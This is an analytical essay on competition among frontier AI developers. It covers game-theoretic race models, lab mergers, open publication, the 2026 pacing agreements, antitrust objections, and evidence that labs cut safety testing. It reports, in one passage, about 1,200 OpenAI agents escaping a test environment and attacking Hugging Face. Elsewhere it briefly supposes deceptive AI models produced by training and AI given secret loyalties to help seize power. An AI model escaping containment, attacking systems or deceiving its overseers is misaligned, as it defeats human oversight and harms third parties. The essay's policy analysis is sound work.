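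In Polborn's numerical example, the gain from winning is a tenth of the loss from a catastrophe. If a developer gives its AI x units of freedom, its chance of winning is x^α divided by the sum of x^α for all developers, where α is the decisiveness. These are the resulting chances of catastrophe, calculated from his formula.

| Developers | Less decisive contest (α = 3) | More decisive contest (α = 30) |
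|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7% | 42% |
| 5 | 4% | 32% |
| 10 | 3% | 21% |

With α at 30, a developer that gives its AI 10 percent more freedom than a rival multiplies its odds of beating that rival by about 17. An advantage that large is worth a great deal of risk when a developer has one rival, but less when it has nine. A developer with no rivals would choose a safer level than any of these. The result holds only if no developer values winning more than it fears a catastrophe. It also has to assume that developers settle on the safest stable outcome, because in this model it is always stable for all of them to be as reckless as possible.

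In both models, a developer may become more cautious as it gains rivals. The models differ on total risk because Polborn assumes one common danger, while Gan adds up the labs' separate dangers. Polborn's opening example, the wartime fear that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere, fits his assumption because if one country's bomb couldn't do that, a similar bomb from another country couldn't either. AI probably poses both kinds of danger. If a widely used training method produces deceptive AI models, it may do so in every lab that uses it, and a tenth lab adds little risk. But a botched training run or a security failure happens to one lab at a time, so more labs mean more chances of one. To the extent that such accidents matter, extra developers add risk even if they make one another more careful.

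In both models, the decisiveness of the contest affects safety more than the number of developers does. In Polborn's model, a two-developer race with decisiveness α = 3 is safer than a ten-developer race with α = 30.

### What one careful lab can achieve

If each developer's speed puts pressure on its rivals, a developer might hope to start a slowdown by slowing down first. According to UChicago Harris, Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors find that when one company convincingly commits to going slowly, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them can end up better off.

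Gan finds that the response depends on the size of the prize and the number of labs. For a small act of restraint by one of several level labs, the others slow down only if

prize ÷ value each lab keeps regardless > N(N − 2)

If one of two labs becomes more careful, the other always slows down at least a little, whatever the size of the prize. With three labs, the others slow down only if the prize is worth more than 3 times what each lab keeps, and with five, more than 15 times. If the prize is smaller than that, they speed up, because the careful lab has left them a better chance of winning. This argument for having fewer labs doesn't depend on how hard they are racing to begin with.

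In the three-lab scenario, the prize is exactly 3 times what each lab keeps, so the other two labs don't respond when one cuts its research share slightly, though they respond somewhat to a large cut. If one lab cuts its share to 0.06 percent, the other two cut theirs from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. That reduction is 27 percent of what the same limit would achieve if it bound all three labs. If one lab cuts its share to 10 percent instead, the risk falls to 68 percent, compared with 52 percent if that limit bound all three.

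Cutting the chance of a catastrophe by 18 percentage points would be an enormous achievement for a single company. But the careful lab would finish far behind the other two and almost certainly lose the prize, so its shareholders would pay for safety that mostly benefits other people.

### What if every lab published everything?

Merging the labs would stop them from getting ahead of one another, but so would sharing all their results. Gan considers an idealized form of open source in which every lab publishes its capability findings immediately. The labs then share one frontier and reach each milestone on the same day, so they are no longer racing.

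Publishing everything also removes the hazard externality. A lab that speeds up in secret gets all the benefit of arriving earlier but counts only a third of the danger. If it publishes everything, its extra work brings all three labs forward, but by only a third as much as if all three had done the work. The lab then gets a third of the time saving and counts a third of the danger, so it weighs the two in the same proportion as the industry would. The condition becomes V = r, and the labs slow to the same pace as under a common rule, because research that immediately helps every competitor is hardly worth funding.

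The AI Futures Project proposes a limited version of this as a regulation. Companies would have to use a minimum share of their compute, starting at about 5 percent and perhaps eventually rising to 25 percent, for safety research with published code and results. The regulator wouldn't need to decide whether each experiment was about safety, since a company that used this compute for capability research would be funding work its competitors could use. However, a company won't want to use its best models and algorithms in experiments it has to publish, so the safety research may be less relevant to the models that matter most. The proposal allows exceptions for code that would reveal how a model is built.

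Real publication would fall short of the ideal in several ways. A lab that waits three months before publishing keeps a three-month head start, which in the three-lab scenario multiplies its odds against each rival by about 1.25. A lab can also keep some of its research private, and it has the most reason to withhold its most valuable findings. Today's open-weight releases are much further from the ideal, because a company can release a model without revealing how it made it or what it is working on next. Even with complete publication, the lab with the most chips could serve more customers, so the labs might compete over compute instead.

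Foreign rivals are a bigger problem. AI Futures Project argues that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have weaker models to distil and worse algorithms to steal. Publishing every finding would instead give Chinese companies the algorithms. They would be level with American companies if they published everything too, but they could pull ahead by keeping their own research private and combining it with the American findings. Gan leaves this possibility out of the model.

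He also considers only the danger that a lab loses control of its AI, and leaves out misuse. Published findings are available to people who want to make weapons as well as to competing labs. The more that capable AI helps attackers over defenders, the more harm publication could do, and a slowdown among the labs would not undo that harm. Full publication therefore makes most sense for findings that give a lab a commercial advantage but don't help anyone cause mass harm, though it will often be difficult to tell in advance which findings those are.

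### Should the developers merge?

Some proposals would reduce the number of developers directly. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that the United States and its allies could carry out frontier training runs in a single public-private project. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AI Project?* (2024) tentatively concludes that a single Western project would do more harm than good, but calls the question very unclear.

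The main benefit of a single project would be that Western companies would stop racing each other. It would also have fewer security systems to defend, and the government could help protect it, so its models would probably be harder for criminals and terrorists to steal. If pooling everyone's chips gave it a larger lead over China, it could stop for tests at the most dangerous stage without falling behind.

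Forethought doubts that the lead would grow much. China might respond by merging its own developers, trying harder to steal the American models or blockading Taiwan. A large government project could also be slow and bureaucratic. And if politicians had justified the merger as a way to beat China, they might find it harder to stop for safety, even with a comfortable lead.

A merger on one side would also leave one Western project facing one Chinese project, not the single developer that is safe in these models, and each might consider the other's victory a disaster. Two labs are safer than three in Gan's model, but two is the worst possible number in Polborn's. Neither model was built for states that fear military defeat, so it would be rash to assume that going from several companies to two national projects would reduce the danger.

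Forethought's most serious objection to a single project is that it would concentrate power. The project would have no Western competitor with the expertise and the motive to expose its wrongdoing. It could keep its best models for itself, since it wouldn't need to sell them to keep up with rivals. It would work closely with the US government, which would leave fewer independent centres of power. A small group inside the project might be able to give the AI secret loyalties without outsiders noticing, and in the worst case use it to seize permanent control of the country. A calculation of the chance that a lab loses control of its AI doesn't include these risks, and a merger could lower that chance while still making the future worse.

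Customers would lose too, because a monopoly lacks the strong incentive that competing companies have to sell better models to more people at lower prices. Forethought regards this as a matter of power as well as money, because people without access to very capable AI would have much less influence than those who controlled it. The government could let many companies adapt the project's models and compete to sell them, or it could restrict the project's lobbying and media investments. But companies in a competitive market have to serve customers to survive, while a monopoly would do so only as long as policy required it, and the project might become powerful enough to ignore that policy.

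Finally, rivals sometimes compete to be safer. They look for faults in one another's models, publish safety research to appear more responsible, and build safer products when customers want them and can tell the difference. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) accepts that companies may have a profit motive for safety if the market demands it or they fear costly regulation, but warns that fierce competition may outweigh that motive. Rivalry probably does less to encourage tests for catastrophic risks, since customers have little reason to pay for protecting strangers. But a monopoly would have no competitors who might discover that its tests for those risks were inadequate.

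The same paper recommends that labs stay separate and collaborate on safety research. This avoids the dangers of a monopoly, but by itself it doesn't make any lab less eager to be first. In Gan's model, making safety research 25 percent more productive would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 63 percent if the labs kept to the same pace. But the labs speed up because the work is safer, so the chance falls only to 66 percent.

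## Can rivals slow down together?

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) open *Racing to Ruin* with this exchange and try to explain why coordination is so hard. Slowing down together matters a great deal in Gan's model, where one lab's restraint achieved only about a quarter of what the same limit would achieve if it bound every lab.

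### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt?

People who think rivals can't slow down together usually describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by building advanced AI whatever the other does, but both are worse off if both build it than if neither does. A more hopeful model is the stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but either can catch a rabbit alone. Each will hunt the stag if he expects the other to help, and will otherwise hunt a rabbit. Hunting the stag together and hunting rabbits separately are both equilibria, meaning that neither hunter gains by changing his choice alone.

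*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* argues that the race becomes a stag hunt once catastrophe is likely enough. In its model, each side either builds superintelligence or pauses. A side that builds alone and keeps control of its AI gains W, and the other side loses W. If both build, each has an even chance of winning. Whenever either side builds, the winner loses control of its AI with probability p, and both sides then lose D. If both pause, both get 0.

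Against a rival that pauses, building is worth (1 − p)W − pD. Neither side wants to break a mutual pause if that is less than 0, or

p > W ÷ (W + D)

The table gives one side's expected payoff when W is 100 and D is 900.

| | 5% chance of catastrophe | 20% chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0 | 0 |
| This side builds alone | 50 | −100 |
| Both build | −45 | −180 |
| Rival builds alone | −140 | −260 |

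If the risk of catastrophe is 5 percent, building is better whatever the rival does, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. At 20 percent, building is still better if the rival builds, but a mutual pause is better than building alone. A mutual pause becomes the better of those two outcomes when the risk passes 10 percent, because a catastrophe in this example is nine times as bad as winning is good.

If the market or a treaty divided the prize so that a lone builder gained only half as much, W would be 50 and the threshold would fall to 50 ÷ 950, or about 5.3 percent. At an 8 percent risk, a lone builder would expect to gain 20 by going after the whole prize but lose 26 by going after half of it. A smaller prize therefore makes mutual restraint possible at lower levels of risk.

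Hunter Ash, who sees no way out of the race, claims that deterrence fails unless the chance of catastrophe is well above 50 percent. The formula gives a threshold of 50 percent or more only for someone who thinks catastrophe is no worse than winning is good. One reader of the essay pointed out that this view isn't absurd for a leader who hopes superintelligence will save him from dying of old age. But Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the chance of an AI takeover at 10 percent or more, which is enough for a stag hunt if they consider catastrophe at least nine times as bad as winning is good.

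How bad it is to lose and which side is likelier to win don't change the threshold, but they do affect how far each side has to trust the other. With a 20 percent risk and the payoffs in the table, a side should pause if it thinks its rival is at least 44 percent likely to pause. If losing were three times as bad as winning is good, it would need to be 62 percent sure. With the original loss but a 12 percent risk, just above the threshold, it would need to be 81 percent sure. The prospect of "permanent subjugation" therefore makes pausing a bigger gamble, but it doesn't turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma.

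The model also assumes that both sides agree on the risk, choose only once and lose nothing by pausing, and that only the winner's AI can cause a catastrophe. If the loser's AI could cause one too, pausing would lower the risk even if the rival kept building. If the risk were high enough, pausing would then be the better choice whatever the rival did.

### When the race has already started

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, by the finance researcher David Tan, comes to a much bleaker conclusion. Two players compete to deploy an AI worth V, which costs I to deploy and has a probability π of being safe. The first to deploy gets a share 1 − S of the value, and the other gets S. Their expected payoffs are

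first: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

second: SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected harm from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same whether a player or its rival goes first, so it doesn't affect that choice. Going first is better than going second if V is greater than I ÷ ((1 − 2S)π). But deploying has a positive expected value only if V is greater than (I + (1 − π)D) ÷ ((1 − S)π).

Suppose I is 10, D is 900, π is 0.8 and the winner takes everything. A player then prefers to go first once the AI is worth 12.5, although deploying it brings an expected net loss until it is worth 237.5. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". A worse catastrophe widens the region because it raises only the upper value.

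The stag hunt and Tan's model conflict less than they seem to. Tan compares going first with going second, so somebody always deploys in his model and the cost of catastrophe cancels out. It also cancels out in the stag hunt when the rival is certain to build. Tan contrasts his model with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which restraint is stable if the cost of catastrophe exceeds the first mover's advantage. They model the choice before a race begins, while he treats the rival's acceleration as given. His result fits developers who no longer believe that anyone else might slow down, but it doesn't show that they are right.

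An equal split of the prize removes the rush in Tan's model, because going first no longer gains a player anything. A less equal split helps little. With the numbers above, giving the second player a third of the prize raises the prize value at which players rush from 12.5 to only 37.5. The second player would need about 49 percent for both to wait as long as their joint interest requires. Making the first player liable for an extra 100 if its AI proves unsafe would also raise the value to 37.5, even if the winner still took the whole prize.

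Distrust of a rival's safety work makes the rush worse. If a developer believes its own AI is five percentage points more likely to be safe than its rival's, going first avoids an expected loss of 45 (0.05 × 900). Deploying costs only 10, so the developer would rather release a commercially worthless AI than let the rival go first. The developers most afraid of catastrophe may therefore hurry the most, and two rivals can each believe that their own AI is the safer one.

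### Slowing down step by step

Real developers can slow down a little, watch what their rivals do and speed up again, rather than choosing once between building and pausing. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that choose their speed at every moment, from zero (a pause) to one (full speed). A safety threshold, which represents alignment research and the readiness of institutions, advances at a fixed speed g between zero and one. There is no risk while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm is above it, a disaster can happen at any moment and would permanently end both firms' profits.

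A firm's profit grows at rate α as its own capability advances and falls at rate β as its rival's does. Since α is larger than β, both firms gain when they advance together. Under a racing strategy, a firm always goes at full speed. Under a pacing strategy, two equally capable firms at the threshold advance only as fast as safety does. If one firm is behind, it races, and the leader can slow down or stop to let it catch up.

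Which strategies are equilibria depends on the rate of disaster during a race.

| Rate of disaster | Equilibrium strategies |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Only racing |
| Between the two cutoffs | Racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Only pacing |

The factor 1 − g is the extra speed a firm gets by racing. The lower cutoff is the profit growth both firms give up when they pace together, and the upper cutoff is the growth one firm gives up when it paces alone.

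In an invented example, α is 0.3 a year, β is 0.2, g is 0.5, and the risk is constant above the threshold. The cutoffs are then 5 and 15 percent a year. If the risk is 10 percent, both firms would earn more if both paced, but each would still race against a rival that always races, so they are in a stag hunt. If the risk is above 15 percent, a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

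In a more winner-take-all market, profits would depend more on who was ahead, so α and β might both rise by 0.2. By the same formulas, the lower cutoff would stay at 5 percent and the upper one would rise to 25 percent. The firms could still pace themselves at the same levels of risk, but they could also get stuck in a race at risks where they would otherwise have slowed down.

Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs. Raising g to 0.8 in the original example lowers them to 2 and 6 percent, because firms that keep pace with safety give up less growth. This is more encouraging than Gan's finding that labs speed up when safety research improves, though the labs in his model can't respond to one another month by month.

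Starting early also matters, because firms already far above the safety threshold would lose too much profit by waiting for safety to catch up, so they keep racing. The firms in this model care only about their own profits, and they might slow down at lower levels of risk if they also counted harm to the public. But the model has only two firms, and a third that refused to slow down could make slowing down much less attractive to both.

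### Progress that rivals can't see

Fudenberg and Koh account for unreleased models by adding a fixed lag between when a firm develops a capability and when it deploys it. Rivals first see the capability at deployment, so a firm that breaks from pacing can race unseen throughout the lag. If g is 0.5 and the lag is six months, the firm gains a lead worth three months of full-speed progress by the time its rival finds out. The rival can then race too, but it can't remove that lead.

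The length of the lag matters only when the risk of disaster is between the two cutoffs, where pacing lasts only if the lag is short enough. Below the lower cutoff the firms won't pace together at all, and above the upper one they can do so with any lag. In the invented example, with a discount rate of 15 percent a year, the firms could tolerate a lag of nearly six years if the rate of disaster were 10 percent a year, about one year if it were 6 percent, and only about ten weeks if it were 5.2 percent. Secrecy is therefore most damaging when the risk is barely high enough to justify pacing. If every rate in the example were ten times as high, the tolerable lags would be a tenth as long.

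Fudenberg and Koh see this as an argument for embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company and could reveal its progress before it releases anything. Their model may understate the need for evaluators, because it assumes a capability is harmless until a firm deploys it. But in July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, roughly 95 percent of the agents were running an internal research model.

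### How far would rivals go before stopping?

*Racing to Ruin* models two firms that advance at the same speed until each decides to stop. A firm that stops cannot restart. Only advancing the frontier creates danger, so once both have stopped, they keep earning money without further risk.

If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, the frontier ends up between two bounds. The lower bound is where a firm would stop if its rival had never started. The upper bound is where a firm tied with its rival would stop if it kept believing the rival was about to stop. Neither firm goes past the upper bound, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will see this and want to stop too.

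In one of the paper's examples, the prize grows with capability and the firms' shares depend on who is ahead. The table gives the bounds for three such contests, calculated from the paper's formulas and the values in its charts. Capability rises by one unit per unit of time.

| Share for a firm one unit ahead | Lower bound | Chance of disaster by then | Upper bound | Chance of disaster by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
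| 50% | 1.0 | 22% | 1.0 | 22% |
| 73% | 1.9 | 44% | 3.5 | 78% |
| 88% | 1.6 | 36% | 4.7 | 94% |

In the top row, neither firm can take any of the other's share, yet both accept a 22 percent risk because the prize is growing. As shares depend more on who is ahead, the worst possible outcome becomes much more dangerous. The lower bound eventually falls because a firm far ahead of a stalled rival already has almost the whole prize.

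A firm loses more by stopping first if its rival is slow to learn that it has stopped. It falls behind while the rival carries on, and the danger continues until the rival notices. If news travels slowly enough, racing until disaster becomes an equilibrium, but the delay has to be very long. In another of the paper's examples, disaster strikes after one unit of time on average, yet racing until disaster is an equilibrium only if news takes more than 15 units on average. When news travels fast, each firm still tries to make the other stop first, but this delays stopping only briefly.

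Lack of trust does more damage. Suppose each firm fears that the other may be a fanatic who will never stop. The results below are for the same example, with news taking two units of time on average.

| Chance that the rival is rational | What rational firms do |
|---|---|
| Below 9% | Race until disaster in every equilibrium |
| 9% to 17% | Either stop at once or race until disaster |
| Above 17% | Stop in most cases |

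If each firm thinks its rival is 50 percent likely to be rational, the chance that two rational firms race forever is at most 4 percent. These thresholds are low because disaster is so close in this example. Firms facing a smaller danger would need to trust each other more.

When trust is low, faster news can also make firms less likely to stop. Suppose there is an 8 percent chance that the rival is rational. If news takes three units of time to arrive, both firms may stop together. If it takes one unit, each firm loses little by waiting for proof that the other has stopped, so neither stops. Stopping first is worthwhile only if news arrives within about half a unit. So an evaluator who quickly reports that a company has stopped may achieve little unless the company's rivals already have some reason to expect it to stop.

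### The attempts of 2026

On 12 September 2026, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to Holland & Knight, he argued that AI was speeding up its own development and safety research could not keep up, and that the Hugging Face incident had shown that the industry's safeguards were insufficient. He wanted companies to take enough time to align and test their best models before deploying them or using them to train successors, but he didn't ask for a moratorium. The news agency ANI listed his three steps as embedded evaluators, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own.

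Musk posted "Dario is right" the same day, and Altman agreed and promised that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators. Altman also said that OpenAI could begin without waiting for legislation or an antitrust exemption, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. Hassabis supported the call, but Mark Zuckerberg didn't endorse it. Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir* reports Zuckerberg's argument that labs already have a strong incentive to fix their models' behaviour, because consumers won't buy a dangerous product.

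In July, staff at frontier companies had made a similar appeal in an open letter with 1,386 signatures. They urged the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI. This was more modest than asking for an immediate slowdown, and it fits the models fairly well, since most of the difficulty lies in checking what rivals are doing.

Trump at first dismissed the idea that AI might destroy humanity as a "HOAX", but on 29 September he and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. Auditors could help reveal hidden work if they report it to rivals or the government. But the Accord doesn't limit how fast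 the companies develop AI, so it is at most part of what a joint slowdown needs.

Tan predicts that a limited disaster won't slow a winner-take-all race, because the prize stays the same. The Hugging Face incident partly tests this. It led to public calls for restraint, and some companies paused work on their own, which is more than he would expect. But neither the Accord nor the evaluator commitments changed what a company gains by being first.

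Progress with China has been slower. Amodei also wrote in his essay that he wanted to slow China down and widen the American lead, according to Tom's Hardware. A longer lead could give American companies more time to test, but it is a poor basis for a joint slowdown. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, the leader lets the follower catch up, so Beijing would have little reason to accept a plan designed to keep it behind. The state newspaper China Daily objected that "a global AI-safety framework that excludes China is not quite global".

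On 25 September, after a summit between Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported. China's statement called it simply an AI dialogue. The channel could help each government learn about the other's accidents, but not necessarily about a secret effort to speed up development. In November, Trump announced "joint guardrails" without giving details. Until the two governments say what each must do and how the other can check, neither has much more reason than before to expect restraint from the other.

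### Is coordinated pacing a cartel?

Critics argue that competitors might also want to slow down together because it would make them richer. Clubic reports that David Sacks accused Anthropic and OpenAI of forming a duopoly and called their request for an antitrust exemption a pretext for building a cartel. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that heavy regulation would strangle new companies because only established ones could afford to comply. It also alleges that METR, an evaluator Amodei favours, has funding and family ties to Anthropic's leadership. Even the appearance of such ties could be a problem, since an evaluator can't reassure companies that don't trust it. Hanley and Rao's *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026) also calls the exemption request "a ruse", but it proposes a way to structure safety talks.

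In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm holds back because it can see when its rival cheats and can respond by racing, much as companies that fix prices keep one another in line. The model leaves out a cartel's motive by assuming that development costs nothing and that both firms profit when they advance together. Real developers spend billions of dollars on training, and some of their progress only moves customers from one company to another. They might therefore earn more by slowing down together even if AI posed no danger, so we can't infer from their willingness to slow down that the danger is great.

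An agreement to slow down could also violate antitrust law. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits competitors from agreeing to restrict output, and Holland & Knight warns that a court could treat a pacing agreement as such a restriction. A law on joint research offers only partial protection. Companies also lack official guidance. The government withdrew its guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and, according to *The “Safety” Cartel*, had still not replaced them in 2026.

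Four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini filed a proposed class action in September against the companies that make those products. They say that an agreement to slow down reduces the value of what they pay for. They say the coordination began in July, when the labs signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. The subscribers accept that AI should slow down for safety, but they object to companies arranging it privately. They don't object to the companies asking the government for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

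David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, replies that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and promote competition. He argues that they fall under the doctrine of ancillary restraints, which permits some limits on competition when a legitimate joint project needs them. His argument is plausible if the danger is real, since a disaster would destroy far more output than a delay would. But it would be a weak defence of a slowdown that went further than safety required.

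John Bergmayer, a lawyer at the advocacy group Public Knowledge, thinks the labs hurt their case by talking about slowing down, because antitrust economists look first at whether an agreement reduces output and only then at its purpose. He suggests it would have been legally safer to agree on safety protocols and let slower releases follow from them. Companies can also break the law by agreeing to do too little. Roger Alford, a law professor and former antitrust official, warns that a joint decision not to adopt safety measures could count as an agreement to hold down quality. The European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion for agreeing not to clean emissions any better than the law required.

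Amodei wrote that the most effective way to pace AI is regulation that covers every American frontier company, including those unwilling to cooperate. Such a rule would largely answer the subscribers' complaint and give each company a better reason than a promise to expect restraint from the others. The concern about newcomers would remain. A rule limited to companies training models near the frontier would spare most small firms but still raise the cost of challenging the leaders.

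## Do developers test less when rivals are close?

Developers have loosened their safety rules with rivals in mind, but they have also stopped training for weeks while rivals were close behind. The formal models predict that a close rival makes a developer less careful when the winner takes most of the prize. A proper test of that prediction would compare developers that face the same danger but differ in how close their rivals are, and nobody has done this with real companies. The closest evidence comes from two experiments with a simple race game and from decisions that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta made in 2025 and 2026.

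### People in a simulated race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of online participants play rival companies. They recruited 471 people, of whom 340 finished. In each round, both players chose between safe and unsafe development without seeing the other's choice. A safe move advanced a player by 1 step and an unsafe move by 1.5. An unsafe move also earned more points immediately. It earned 2.4 points if the rival chose safe development and 2 if the rival chose unsafe, compared with 1 and 0.6 for a safe move. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last.

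Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split them. Only the winner then risked a setback, which would wipe out everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of the winner's moves that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60 percent, for example, a winner who had been unsafe half the time faced a 30 percent risk.

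The table gives a player's expected points over nine rounds, the average length of a race, calculated from these rules.

| Maximum risk | Both always safe | Both always unsafe | One unsafe move against a rival who is always safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 103 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 99 |

A half-step lead is enough to win the whole prize, so a player whose rival stays safe needs only one unsafe move. In a nine-round game, that move carries a risk of only 10 percent even when the maximum risk is 90 percent. Players therefore have an incentive to be at least a little unsafe at every level of risk, although playing unsafe in every round is disastrous when the maximum is high.

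Fernández Domingos and Han predicted in advance that players would act more safely with a maximum risk of 90 percent than with 60, but about 56 percent of moves were unsafe in both groups. Players' taste for risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, didn't predict unsafe play either. A group with a maximum risk of 10 percent, which the researchers added later, made 64 percent of its moves unsafe. That difference is barely statistically significant, and it is no longer significant in regressions that control for nationality and other characteristics. Controlling for nationality matters because 69 percent of the 10 percent group were South African, compared with 23 and 43 percent of the other two groups.

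The researchers then looked for patterns they hadn't predicted. In their main regression, the rival's previous move was the best predictor of whether a player would be unsafe. A player who would otherwise be unsafe half the time was unsafe about 65 percent of the time after the rival made an unsafe move. Some pairs were more unsafe than others throughout, so part of this increase may not be a response to the rival. In a regression that allows for such differences, the figure is about 57 percent, and the effect narrowly misses statistical significance.

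The evidence for the effect of falling behind, which the paper's title refers to, is weaker. The next table uses the main regression to estimate how often players who would make unsafe moves half the time when level with their rival would make them when one step behind. One step behind means the rival has made two more unsafe moves.

| Previous round | Chance of an unsafe move when one step behind |
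|---|---|
| Both were safe | 57% |
| Only the rival was unsafe | 52% |
| Only this player was unsafe | 46% |
| Both were unsafe | 45% |

Players took more risks when behind mainly if both players had just made safe moves, and even that effect is barely significant (p = 0.048). It isn't significant if the regression leaves out the player's first move. Players who had just made an unsafe move were, if anything, safer when behind. Players' positions also resulted from their earlier choices, so the experiment can't separate the effect of being behind from the habits of people who fall behind.

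### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play the same game, with the same rules and payoffs as the human experiment. The team included both researchers from that experiment. Over the first five rounds, the share of unsafe moves ranged from 17 percent for GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite; for people it was 56 percent. Claude Opus 5 almost always made unsafe moves when the maximum risk was low and almost never did when it was high. It responded to risk much more strongly than people did.

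The models' choices depended heavily on their instructions. Models made unsafe moves 51 to 98 percentage points more often when told to act as the most risk-seeking executive than as the most cautious. We therefore can't treat a model's score as a measure of a stable attitude to safety, or as a forecast of what a human executive would do.

It also isn't clear that the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension mainly on a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, which wasn't one of the seven they compared with people. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out how a move would change the race only 22 percent of the time. We can't infer from this how well the larger models understood the game, but it does show that a model can recall the rules without being able to follow the race.

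GPT-5-nano chose unsafe moves 16 percent of the time in races with three players, 27 percent with four and 22 percent with five, so it didn't become steadily more or less careful as the number of rivals grew. Adding players also changed the payoffs for each move, so these races don't isolate the effect of having more rivals.

### What the experiments left fixed

In both experiments the winner always got all 100 points, so we can't tell from the results whether players would have been safer if the runner-up had kept a third or half of them. That comparison matters most for the argument about winner-take-all competition. Every participant also had a rival, so we can't compare them with people who developed the technology alone to see how much of the unsafe play was due to competition.

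Older experiments offer some indirect evidence. Fernández Domingos and Han cite studies of tournaments in which people often took more risk when the contest was closer to winner-take-all or when they had little chance of winning. But people in a tournament usually risk their own earnings, as the winners in the race game did. An AI developer that skips a test may put the public at risk, and people might be more careful or less careful with other people's safety than with a £2 prize.

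### Shorter tests at OpenAI

The best-known report of a developer testing less came in April 2025, when the Financial Times wrote that OpenAI had cut the time for testing new models to days. The report drew on eight people familiar with the matter, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). GPT-4 was tested for six months, while testers had only days for the new o3 model, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. The sources said OpenAI wanted to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI. A current tester quoted in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* thought the company should have been growing more cautious.

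Many outlets repeated the story, but they all relied on the same unnamed sources. METR partly supported it on the record, saying that it had "relatively little time" with o3 and that its tests were shorter than those it had run on the earlier o1, according to TechTwisted's *AI Safety Concerns Rise as OpenAI's Testing Partner Reveals Limited Evaluation Time*. OpenAI denied that it was compromising on safety. Johannes Heidecke, speaking for the company, said that it had struck a "good balance", according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025).

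Testing time is an imperfect measure of how thorough the testing was. OpenAI's safety framework, which it revised the same month, relies on automated tests backed by deeper reviews, The Decoder reported. Automation could fit more checks into less time, but it doesn't help an outside group that needs weeks to learn how a model behaves, and METR's complaint was about that kind of work. The insiders' account makes rivalry a likely cause of the hurry, but it doesn't show how much longer OpenAI would have tested without rivals, because GPT-4 and o3 differed in many other ways.

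### Safety rules that mention rivals

In its revised Preparedness Framework, OpenAI reserves the right to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, and it must announce the adjustment publicly. It must also judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

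Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, say the clause covers even models at OpenAI's highest risk level, "critical", although its wording refers only to a "high-risk system". They also report that OpenAI would now release a "high" risk model with suitable safeguards, whereas it had previously said it wouldn't release anything above "medium". It also stopped testing models before release for their ability to manipulate people, and would handle that danger through its terms of service. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, objected that the framework no longer required tests of fine-tuned models (versions given extra training for a particular use), though he was glad overall that the company had updated it. Marcus thought the clause about rivals foreshadowed a race to the bottom.

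Rivalry explains that clause, but not necessarily the rest. A safety researcher outside OpenAI told Goldman and Kahn that manipulation is hard to test for before release, which would be a reason to drop those tests even without competitors.

The clause is more dangerous for some kinds of harm than for others. If a rival has released a model that helps anyone write dangerous malware, criminals can already use it, so a second model with weak safeguards may add little harm. But when one developer loses control of a model, the next such accident is no less likely or harmful, so a rival's carelessness is no reason to relax safeguards against it. The third condition, on overall risk, should in principle cover this difference, but OpenAI itself judges whether the condition is met. If several developers had similar clauses, each could also lower its safeguards to just above those of the least careful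 one, and standards would fall across the industry.

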